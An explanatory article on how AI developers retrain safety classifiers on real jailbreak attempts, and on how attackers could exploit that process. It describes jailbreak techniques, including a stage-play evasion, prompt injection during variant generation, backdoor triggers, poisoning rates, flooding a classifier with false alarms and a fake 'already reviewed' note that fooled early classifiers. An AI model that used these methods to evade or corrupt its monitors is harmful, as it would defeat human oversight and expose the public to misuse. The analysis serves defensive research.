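# Training AI Safeguards on Real Attack Attempts, and How Attackers Can Exploit It

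## What it means to train on attack attempts

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, forbid certain uses, such as getting help to build a biological weapon. An attack attempt is any prompt or conversation meant to make a model do what its developer forbids, whether or not it succeeds. It may be a blunt request, or it may use a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, lists role-play, odd encodings and translation into a less common language among the known techniques.

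Developers record such attempts and train their safeguards on some of them. For example, when Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 in mid-2026, it added a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Attackers have long known that spam filters and malware scanners are updated on whatever samples arrive.

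A defence gains little from training on another copy of an attack it already stops. It gains most from the attacks that got through, but many of the people who find those attacks want the defence to fail. When developers train on their attacks, these people supply a small part of the next training set. Developers can pay friendly testers to look for weaknesses first, but they cannot safely ignore what hostile users discover.

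### From the log to the next release

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for instructions for making a toxic gas, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a scene from a play in which a retired chemist talks an apprentice through the work, and the chatbot answers.

The developer's servers log the conversation. Whether and how long the company keeps it depends on its retention rules and, in some products, on a setting the user controls. At this point, nothing distinguishes the play from millions of other conversations.

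A safety classifier is a separate model that detects harmful prompts or answers and flags or blocks them. One classifier was already running live and missed the scene. A second, slower one checks stored conversations afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that such offline monitors can do better than live ones because no user is waiting on them. In the invented case, the monitor automatically flags the chemist's lines as working instructions, using a threshold the safety team chose. Outsiders sometimes find an attack before the monitor does. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most questions in a dangerous field, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for others.

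A human reviewer, or another language model working from the developer's written policy, then labels the conversation harmful without consulting the user who wrote the scene.

Staff choose which attack attempts to act on. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a triage by severity, and the company also considers whether a jailbreak is publicly known, how capable the model remains when jailbroken, what a fix would cost and how it would affect legitimate users. The stage play moves to the next step because it yields sound chemistry, whereas staff might drop a trick that yields garbled chemistry.

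A classifier trained on a single jailbreak, such as a play about a chemist, might learn to block only plays about chemists. Developers therefore have a language model write many variants of each observed jailbreak, a step called proliferation. A variant might replace the chemist with a ship's cook, or the play with a radio script. *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, introduced the method and tested how well defences work when the defender has seen only one successful jailbreak of each kind. The strongest defence in that experiment was fine-tuning a classifier, which means training an existing one further on new examples. This defence also improved the most when given extra variants.

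An engineer writes the instruction for proliferation, but the language model writes the variants, and it reads the attacker's text to do so. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model should only process as data. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so the model may follow a sentence hidden in the stage play instead of the engineer's request.

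Engineers train the classifier on a mix of the variants and harmless conversations, since a classifier that saw only attacks could learn to flag everything. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recreated this process for their experiments in *Rapid Poison*, using 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 ordinary chatbot queries. After training, the safety team tests the new classifier on harmless traffic and on attacks kept out of training, and sets the score above which it will block. Whoever has authority over the product decides whether to release the classifier. Anthropic says that building a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, though deployment can add days.

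After that, the stage play no longer works as a jailbreak, and with luck the radio script doesn't either. Retraining a safety classifier soon after a new jailbreak appears, using variants generated from a few examples, is called rapid response.

### The classifier and the chat model

The developer could also use the same exchange for refusal training, which trains the chat model itself to decline harmful requests. Beyond labeling the exchange, the developer might write the reply the chatbot should have given and train the model on the request paired with that reply, or score the model's own replies and reward refusals.

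A safety classifier has one narrow job, and a developer can replace it without changing the model it guards. Developers can also combine several classifiers, as in the cascade that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, where a classifier that needs more compute runs only on content that an earlier one has flagged. Updates to such a system can take hours or days. By contrast, a chat model learns to refuse along with everything else it does, so training it on attacks about chemists on stage may also change how it responds to a novelist. The developer therefore has to retest far more than safety, and new versions tend to come months apart. One exception came in December 2025, when OpenAI shipped a newly trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, after its automated testing found a new class of prompt injection.

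An attacker has reason to care whether an attempt will be used to train the classifier or the chat model behind it. An attacker who tries to corrupt the classifier may find out within days whether it worked, then adjust and try again. The classifier's training set may also be small enough for a handful of submissions to affect it. But the damage is limited, because a corrupted classifier only makes some wrong decisions about what to block, and the chat model can still refuse what gets through. Corrupting the chat model could change what it tells everyone who uses it. However, the attacker may wait months for a result and has little way of telling which examples the developer used, and those examples are mixed with a much larger body of other data.

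### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can fail in two directions. The invented counts below describe one that has read 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are attack attempts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Harmless inputs are so much more common than harmful ones that, even with a 1% false positive rate, only about one flag in twelve points to a real attack.

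Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden answer. Suppose the classifier flags and blocks 90 of 100 attempts, and the chat model refuses six of the ten that the classifier misses. Four attempts succeed, so the attack success rate is 4%, while the classifier's false negative rate is 10%.

Developers balance missed attacks against false positives by setting the blocking threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the design behind Anthropic's live classifiers, reports using the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed ceilings. One ceiling allowed a rise of at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's own service, the system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about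 19 conversations.

Those ceilings give an attacker a second way to do damage, which is to make the classifier flag more innocent people. A classifier that flags too many is unusable, and Huang and colleagues point out that a developer facing this may loosen the threshold and let more real attacks through. Raising false alarms in a single subject may be enough. A classifier that blocked most questions about molecular biology would make the product useless to biologists, while the average false alarm rate across all traffic might barely rise.

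### Evasion and poisoning

The stage play was a case of evasion, since the user wrote an input to fool a trained model without changing the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish evasion, which happens at deployment, from poisoning, which happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker places crafted examples in training data to change what the trained model does. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates this from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure. An ordinary chatbot user can't access the procedure but can write text that may end up in the next model's training data.

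A single message can both evade a system and poison its training. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) discusses systems that detect unusual activity and keep training on the traffic they monitor. If an attack goes undetected, the system learns to treat similar traffic as legitimate, which makes the next attack harder to spot. The survey still classes these cases as evasion, because the poisoning is usually a by-product.

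Rapid response reverses that by-product. An attempt that gets through and is later discovered enters training with the label "harmful", so an ordinary evasion strengthens the next classifier. To poison a classifier this way, an attacker has to want the monitor to find the attempt and has to write it so that the classifier learns the wrong thing from it.

A classifier trained on poisoned data may learn a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature the attacker chose. For example, a classifier might work normally except that it passes any attack that mentions a certain lighthouse. Backdoors combine the two kinds of attack, because the attacker must first get crafted examples into the training data and later mention the lighthouse in a live prompt. They are hard to notice because ordinary tests don't mention the lighthouse, so the classifier performs normally on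 them.

The usual measure of the attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that comes from the attacker. Huang and colleagues used a training set of 6,000 examples, so a rate of 1% meant about 60 of them. An attacker could reach that rate with 18 crafted submissions, because the pipeline started from 900 collected jailbreaks and turned each into roughly three variants. At that rate, the attacks badly damaged the classifier. The figure of 18 is specific to this set-up, and a developer who collects more jailbreaks, or relies less on each one, would be harder to attack this way.

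### How much of an example the attacker writes

A training example for a classifier consists of a text and a label. An attacker has one of three degrees of control over them, depending on how the example enters the training data.

When a safeguard is trained on logged attempts, the attacker writes the text but does not choose its label. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) treats this as the typical situation in poisoning, where the attacker has to craft samples that somebody else will label as desired. Fendley and colleagues define "clean-label" attacks as those in which a human labeller would judge every label correct, while "dirty-label" attacks pair a text with a wrong label. Rapid response restricts the attacker further, because the text must still work as an attack for the developer to have a reason to collect it, and the attacker cannot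 tamper with the harmless half of the training set. Proliferation weakens the restriction somewhat. The variants inherit the label "harmful" from the original, so an attacker who can steer what they say can get harmless text into training under that label.

User ratings let the attacker influence the label too. Many chatbots let users rate an answer as good or bad, and a developer can use these ratings to train the chat model to give answers people prefer. A hostile user can then write a prompt that gets a particular answer and rate that answer as good. This influence is limited because the developer chooses which ratings to use, and the attacker's are mixed with everyone else's. Vassilev and colleagues list training from human feedback as one of the stages open to poisoning, because it may deliberately draw on large numbers of people.

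Chat models begin their training by learning to predict the next word in enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. No reviewer labels these pages. The model learns to predict the page's own text, so an attacker who writes a whole page controls both the input and the correct answer. The attacker doesn't need a popular website to get a page into the training data. Some training sets consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy domains on the list and replace the content they serve.

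The attacker has greater control here, but the crafted text is mixed with far more text from other sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 520 billion parameters calls for about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A single page is a tiny share of that, but an attacker can publish many, and crafted pages may be very difficult to find in a collection that large.

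## How real attack attempts become training data

The invented stage play went straight from the developer's log into a training set. Real developers have described parts of this path in safety reports, policies and blog posts. Anthropic, whose descriptions are among the most detailed, explains at length how it finds attacks but says much less about which text it then trains on.

### Live traffic

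Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. Misuse can also lead to changes in the chat model. When the safety team finds harmful answers, it can ask the fine-tuning teams to update the reward model, which scores Claude's answers during training (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). A quicker fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation. For example, Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on its chat website while it worked on a fix in training.

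This leaves open whether a user's own words enter a training set. Engineers could copy a conversation into it, in which case the attacker writes training text. Or they could read the conversation, work out the trick and write new examples themselves, so that the attacker influences only what the examples are about.

The same uncertainty applies to the most serious misuse. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for tracking dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. It says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. What it learned from a fake dating app might be a prompt worth copying or a pattern of account activity unrelated to the wording of any prompt.

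Anthropic's statements about user data in general are hard to reconcile. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among its data sources, alongside web crawling, licensing, human annotation and synthetic data. But in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The company was responding to a dispute over an enzyme system its AI agents had found. A former Copenhagen researcher said a team there had already shared essentially the same unpublished finding with Claude.

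If that denial was about all of Claude's training, it fits poorly with the consumer terms Anthropic introduced in 2025. Those terms allowed Anthropic to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and on chats flagged for safety review even if they did. But the denial may have concerned only the researchers' conversations. It also leaves open what data Anthropic uses to train its safety classifiers, although some of these are fine-tuned versions of Claude. And although the terms permit training on flagged chats, Anthropic may not have done so.

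Little other information is public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article published by deeplearning.ai, lists the training data and methods of Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, as undisclosed. Some of this secrecy is for security. Anthropic redacted its 2025 safeguards report partly to withhold information that could help attackers, and a description of exactly which submissions are used for training would help someone trying to poison the training data.

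OpenAI's 2022 paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* describes training the company's moderation classifier partly on production traffic. OpenAI scored a random sample of that traffic with the current classifier, then selected some texts for labelling at random, some because they scored high for harm and some because the classifier was unsure about them. It retrained the classifier on the labelled texts and repeated the process.

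The selection step saves labellers time, because harmful text is rare and they would otherwise spend most of their time on innocent messages. But it also favours attackers who write messages to confuse the classifier, because those messages are more likely to be chosen than ordinary ones.

OpenAI has recently spoken more broadly, saying on its page *Safety at every step* that it uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to deployment. The company now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Monitoring on that scale would find many attack attempts, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trains on them.

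### Attacks that developers ask for

Anthropic's clearest published example of training on attacks used data from red-teamers, people who attack a system with its developer's permission. Anthropic took about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, split them by date and had language models write variants of the earlier half. It then trained a classifier on the variants and tested it on the later half, and far fewer of those attacks succeeded.

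Red-team prompts are easier to label than customer traffic because the developer already knows what the writer was trying to do. In one public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. A strange chemistry request in that challenge was almost certainly an attack, while the same request from a customer might come from a student, a novelist or a poisoner.

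However, very few people produced good attacks. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Because so few people wrote the good attacks, proliferation would give each of them unusual influence over the training set.

Anthropic also receives attacks from strangers through its bug bounty, an ongoing programme that pays for universal jailbreaks. The company calculates that its top reward equals $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find. Someone who submitted a jailbreak designed to mislead the next classifier might be paid for it.

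Government testers get much more access to the system. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving two government institutes early classifiers, details of the safeguards' design and unprotected versions of the model. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so they could reword an attack and see how its score changed.

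The testers found that some early classifiers would let an attack through if it contained a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this weakness. Another jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the one exploit. Some attacks can therefore improve a defence without becoming training examples. The testers also built a system that automatically refines weak jailbreaks into stronger ones, and Anthropic says it is using one of the results to improve its safeguards. In that case, people the company trusted directed a program that produced the attack.

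It is harder to know whether to trust contractors, whom developers hire in large numbers to talk to their models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped the biological filters from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged. Anthropic later ran the human side of the affected conversations through Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

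Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have found work at one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. It was concerned that such a person might get help with biological weapons. A hostile red-teamer would also be writing attacks at the developer's request, and the developer has less reason to suspect those than a stranger's prompts.

Developers also collect attacks from public places. Anthropic's staff watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and compare what they find with activity on their own service. The vendors that search black markets for jailbreaks also look for stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. Keys from organisations exempt from the live classifiers are especially valuable because a thief can use them without a jailbreak.

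A forum post is about the easiest way for an attacker to get text to a safety team. The poster can stay anonymous and doesn't need an account with the developer. Developers can also benefit from such posts without training on them. To test its classifiers, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples. It left out techniques so convoluted that even an unrestricted model couldn't answer. The techniques may have come from attackers, but Anthropic chose the questions.

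### From a flag to a label

Attacks in live traffic are mixed with other requests, so the developer first has to find them. Anthropic's live classifiers are versions of Claude that either follow written instructions or are specially trained, and several can check the same conversation for different kinds of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrower set of cases, it stops the answer entirely.

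The live classifier's decision is a poor training label on its own, because the classifier misses some attacks and blocks some requests that Anthropic doesn't consider dangerous. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution because they are close to forbidden ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider margin for that model because it was better at hacking. A developer who reused every blocked prompt as an example of an attack would teach the next classifier that requests in this margin are attacks.

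Slower checks can use more context. Anthropic's hierarchical summarization summarizes individual exchanges, then examines the summaries together. Anthropic designed it to catch misuse that looks innocent one message at a time, such as running a network of fake social media accounts. A single request for 20 friendly comments about a politician is unremarkable, but an account that makes the same request every hour is more suspicious.

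These checks need stored conversations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) notes that users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Some business customers, however, have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. The system was in public testing at the time. If the text never leaves that cloud, Anthropic can learn that an attack happened but can't add the attacker's words to its training data.

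People handle a small part of this traffic. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* (undated) says that human reviewers audit Anthropic's automated systems and decide difficult cases, and that its enforcement team regularly checks the classifiers. These decisions would make good training labels, but the document doesn't explain how often Anthropic uses them as labels or what happens when a reviewer and a classifier disagree.

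### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes a way to check far more conversations. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm, and whether it refused. It also gives the conversation a priority score for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence.

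Self-assessment takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system still holds the intermediate calculations. A separate classifier would have to read everything again. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed to run Claude, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an account of the method by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation that follows.

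On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model working from instructions, so these percentages measure agreement between two models. An attack that both models missed would not lower either detection figure. Because most conversations are harmless, many of the flags will be false even at a 1% false positive rate, so reviewers depend heavily on the priority score.

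The labels used to train Claude for this task also came from a model. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, read Anthropic's safety rules and wrote example assessments. Engineers trained Claude to produce similar ones, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for details such as identifying the correct category of harm and giving a priority score close to the stronger model's.

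During the first stage, the engineers excluded the user's messages and Claude's ordinary answers from the training objective, so Claude read the attacks but practised writing only the assessments. This should keep it from learning to imitate attackers, but their text can still affect which wording it learns to associate with harm. Claude can also inherit any blind spot in the stronger model's judgement.

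However, Claude seems to learn more than a list of forbidden subjects. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, it still caught nearly as many cases of the missing kind. Model size mattered much more. Of the four sizes tested, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that fools Claude may also fool the assessment, because the same model does both jobs. A separate classifier avoids this dependence, but it still has to read what the attacker wrote. The false note about human review got past Anthropic's early classifiers without having to fool the chat model. Still, an attacker facing a separate classifier may have to fool two different models, while the same wording might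 be enough to get past both Claude and its self-assessment.

Anthropic's own tests give some support to this worry. Using self-assessment to block attacks live cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, which attributes the limited effect to attackers seeing which wording is blocked and trying again. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so an attacker who gets an answer can't tell whether Claude also flagged the conversation. Each night it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team.

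The system has found misuse that other methods missed. In one review, it caught more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. That volume would be a problem for a developer who copied every flagged conversation into a training set, because one customer could supply a large share of the examples.

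Zhang and colleagues also say that self-assessment has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers since June. The most direct way would be to train those classifiers on the attacks they missed. Staff might instead have noticed a gap and rewritten a classifier's instructions. If they did train on the conversations that self-assessment flagged, the attacker's text could reach a new classifier with a label from Claude, which learned from another model how to assign labels. A human might have checked only a few of those labels.

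### Synthetic data and the nuclear classifier

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the examples themselves, usually with the help of a language model. They know the intended label of each example before they generate it, and they can generate as many examples of a rare attack as they need. They also don't need to use customers' private conversations. Attackers can't directly contribute to the training data unless the developer starts from a real jailbreak.

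Anthropic used synthetic data for a classifier that detects attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so neither could freely share its best examples with the other.

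After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some innocent. NNSA staff checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the system based on their comments. In this case, specialists decided what counted as dangerous, and no hostile user wrote any of the test prompts.

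The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas conversations about building nuclear weapons are extremely rare in real traffic. The test may also have had too few harmless prompts to rule out occasional false alarms. If it had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have about a 1 in 11 chance of flagging none of them.

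Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It caught prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was there. But it also flagged harmless conversations about the news, because events in the Middle East had made nuclear weapons a common topic. Real conversations were harder to classify than the synthetic ones, which were clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

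Hierarchical summarization corrected the mistake by analyzing several flagged conversations together and identifying them as harmless discussions of current events. The order of these steps matters if a developer reuses the flags for training, because a classifier retrained on the first set would have learned to flag worried questions about a war as attempts to build a bomb.

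## What models gain from training on past attacks

Training on labelled attacks reliably protects a model against more attacks of the same kind. It is harder to say how far the protection extends, because test results depend on who wrote the attacks and whether they could study the new defence first, which they could not in most published experiments.

### Training against the worst case

In ordinary training, a model learns from examples as they come. In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it to handle those correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this for image classifiers as a single optimisation problem. Their formula averages over every picture the classifier might meet. For a training set of $n$ pictures, it becomes:

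$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Each $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ is its correct label. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average over all the pictures. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ is a score that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker may add a change $\delta_i$ to each picture, chosen from the set of allowed changes $\mathcal{S}$. In these experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ limited how much each pixel could change, so the altered picture looked almost the same to a person.

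The inner "max" is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that produces the largest loss. The outer "min" is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that keep this worst loss small on average. Training alternates between the two. The computer searches for a damaging change to each picture in a batch, then updates the parameters on the altered pictures, keeping their original labels. It repeats the search after each update because the updated model has different weaknesses.

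A near-zero worst-case loss on every picture the classifier might receive would guarantee that no allowed change could fool it. Real networks fall short of that. Against the strongest attacks the researchers tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, and their best for small colour photographs was right 46% of the time. Even a perfect solution would protect only against the changes in $\mathcal{S}$.

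$\mathcal{S}$ is hard to define for language. A user can translate a request, turn it into a play or spread it over twenty messages, and none of these is a small change to the text. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research plan for training AI systems from human feedback, noted that allowed changes are hard to define in general. It suggested training AI agents to look for failures, much as a red team does. A user would then review the failures and add them to the training data. The paper also warned that this might require too much data to be practical.

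Developers who train on logged attacks let real people do the inner search. The problem then becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta,\, a_i,\, y_i)$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the collected attacks, any variants of them and some harmless conversations, and each $y_i$ is a label. There is no "max" left. The developer simply minimises the average loss over a fixed list.

This takes much less compute and focuses training on what attackers actually do. Human attackers also find tricks that no search over small changes would reach. But the method offers no guarantee, because the list contains only attacks that somebody tried and somebody else noticed. The attackers were also looking for weaknesses in the old model, so the list is a poor guide to the new model's weaknesses. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly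 noted that adversarial training generally needs examples of a failure before it can fix it.

### Rapid response, step by step

*Rapid Response* tested how much a developer could learn from very few examples. It assumed the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards but not while the model is answering.

The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies. In one, a second language model keeps rewording a request until it works. Another leads the conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and a third writes the request in a cipher. The researchers ran each strategy on 100 harmful requests to collect training examples and on a different 100 to create a test set. For a second test set, they altered each strategy, for example by replacing the cipher with Morse code, and used another 100 requests.

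The researchers then gave the defender a single successful example of each strategy. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read each example, summarised how it worked and wrote a jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful request. It did this about 1,000 times per strategy.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that reads a prompt before the chat model does, on the observed jailbreaks, their variants and harmless queries from WildChat. They then set the blocking threshold so that the system would refuse as many harmless queries as it had before. Otherwise, the classifier could have caught more jailbreaks simply by blocking more prompts of every kind.

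Across three chat models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the original strategies and more than 15 for the altered ones.

Most of the benefit came from proliferation, which uses a language model to write variants of the observed jailbreaks. Across the two test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the classifier on copies of the observed jailbreaks alone, compared with 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy. More capable language models wrote somewhat better variants. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, although the improvement was uneven.

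The researchers also tried four other defences, including text-matching rules written by a language model. After one example of each attack strategy, these rules cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold, but they were much less effective once the attacks changed. Fine-tuning, the strongest of the five defences, also raised refusals of harmless queries the least.

That last result slightly overstates the method's benefit. The harmless queries in training and in testing both came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on before fine-tuning. The paper acknowledges that fine-tuning may have helped partly by familiarizing the classifier with WildChat. A developer whose customers write differently from WildChat's users might see more false alarms.

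The test attacks also came from fixed sets, so no attacker probed the retrained classifier and adapted to it. The paper warns that attackers who learn how a developer's rapid response works may design attacks around it, which could include attacks meant to corrupt the retraining.

Fixing a vulnerability quickly helps more when the attacker needs a model's assistance for a long time. If a single answer is enough to cause a disaster, a fix the next day is too late. Anthropic argued in its 2025 safeguards report that someone building a biological or chemical weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten, assuming the company heard about them quickly.

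### Attacks from a later date

Anthropic's own test of rapid response is closer to what a developer faces, because it trained on variants of earlier red-team attacks and tested on later ones. A random split of the roughly 16,000 prompts could have put near-copies of the same jailbreak in both the training and test sets, and a classifier might then have scored well by memorising wording. Splitting by date at least required the classifier to handle the red-teamers' later attempts.

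Training cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. If that half held about 8,000 prompts, successful attacks fell from roughly 880 to 42.

However, these were red-team prompts, not customer logs. The participants were all working on the same project, so their later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than an outsider's would. They also wrote all the attacks before the new classifier existed. Because red-teamers mostly send attacks, the result doesn't measure how the classifier would perform on ordinary traffic.

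The new classifier also had a higher false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions, 21.5% compared with 17.9% for the old one. Anthropic thought it was probably blocking general biology questions more often. It believed that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would largely solve the problem, but the report includes no test of this.

According to the report, Anthropic had found in earlier work that training against one category of jailbreak could also protect against categories left out of training. If that holds widely, training on past attacks would make a defence better over time at stopping new kinds of attack. Anthropic still expected some attacks to get around this kind of training completely. It allowed one to ten days for adjusting a classifier, but weeks to months for attacks that needed a new kind of defence.

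### How quickly a detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a classifier goes out of date when it is trained once and never updated. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a classifier on the first month of data. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

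The obvious remedy, having people label new prompts every week, is expensive, so the researchers tried having the detector label them instead. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set with those labels. They then trained a new detector on everything collected so far and used it to label the next week's prompts.

With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, a detector that never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Weekly retraining cut this to 0.3%, whether the detector learned from its own labels or from perfect human ones. Its own labels seem to have worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. A new jailbreak was usually similar enough to the previous week's for the old detector to recognise it, and the retrained detector could then learn the unfamiliar parts.

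Self-training needs a good initial detector. When the researchers used only one week of human labels and allowed 1% false positives, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and the one that never retrained caught 98%, so retraining gained nothing. To save computing, they also tried retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about. For a detector with a full month of human labels, this lowered the share caught from 99.8% to 97.8%, again no better than not retraining. The researchers ran these comparisons only once, so differences of half a point may be chance, but the two-point drop is a useful warning against self-training on only the least certain prompts. OpenAI's moderation system also favoured texts that its classifier was unsure about, but people labelled them.

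The data probably made self-labelling look easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users shared and voted on them. The researchers simulated each day's attacks by drawing templates according to their votes and inserting a different harmful request each time. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, so most of these attacks gave the detector wording it had already processed, with a new request inserted.

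Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector and do not write prompts to get past it. This may be fair for people who copy a popular jailbreak from a website, but it is generous for a determined attacker. The assumption is especially important here because if such an attacker fools the detector, self-labelling adds the attack to the training set as a harmless prompt.

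The researchers tested the detector on attacks from two automated methods that produce text unlike anything in their collection. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks from one method and 14% from the other, even though the attacks weren't designed to target it.

To find such attacks, the researchers built a second system that classifies prompts by their effect on a model instead of their wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request inside it. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same jailbreak, each for a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five of these kinds of harm, the system treats the original prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 51% of the successful attacks from one new method and 79% from the other. On the main collection, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector. The researchers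 suggested using it to alert human analysts, who could add what they found to the training data.

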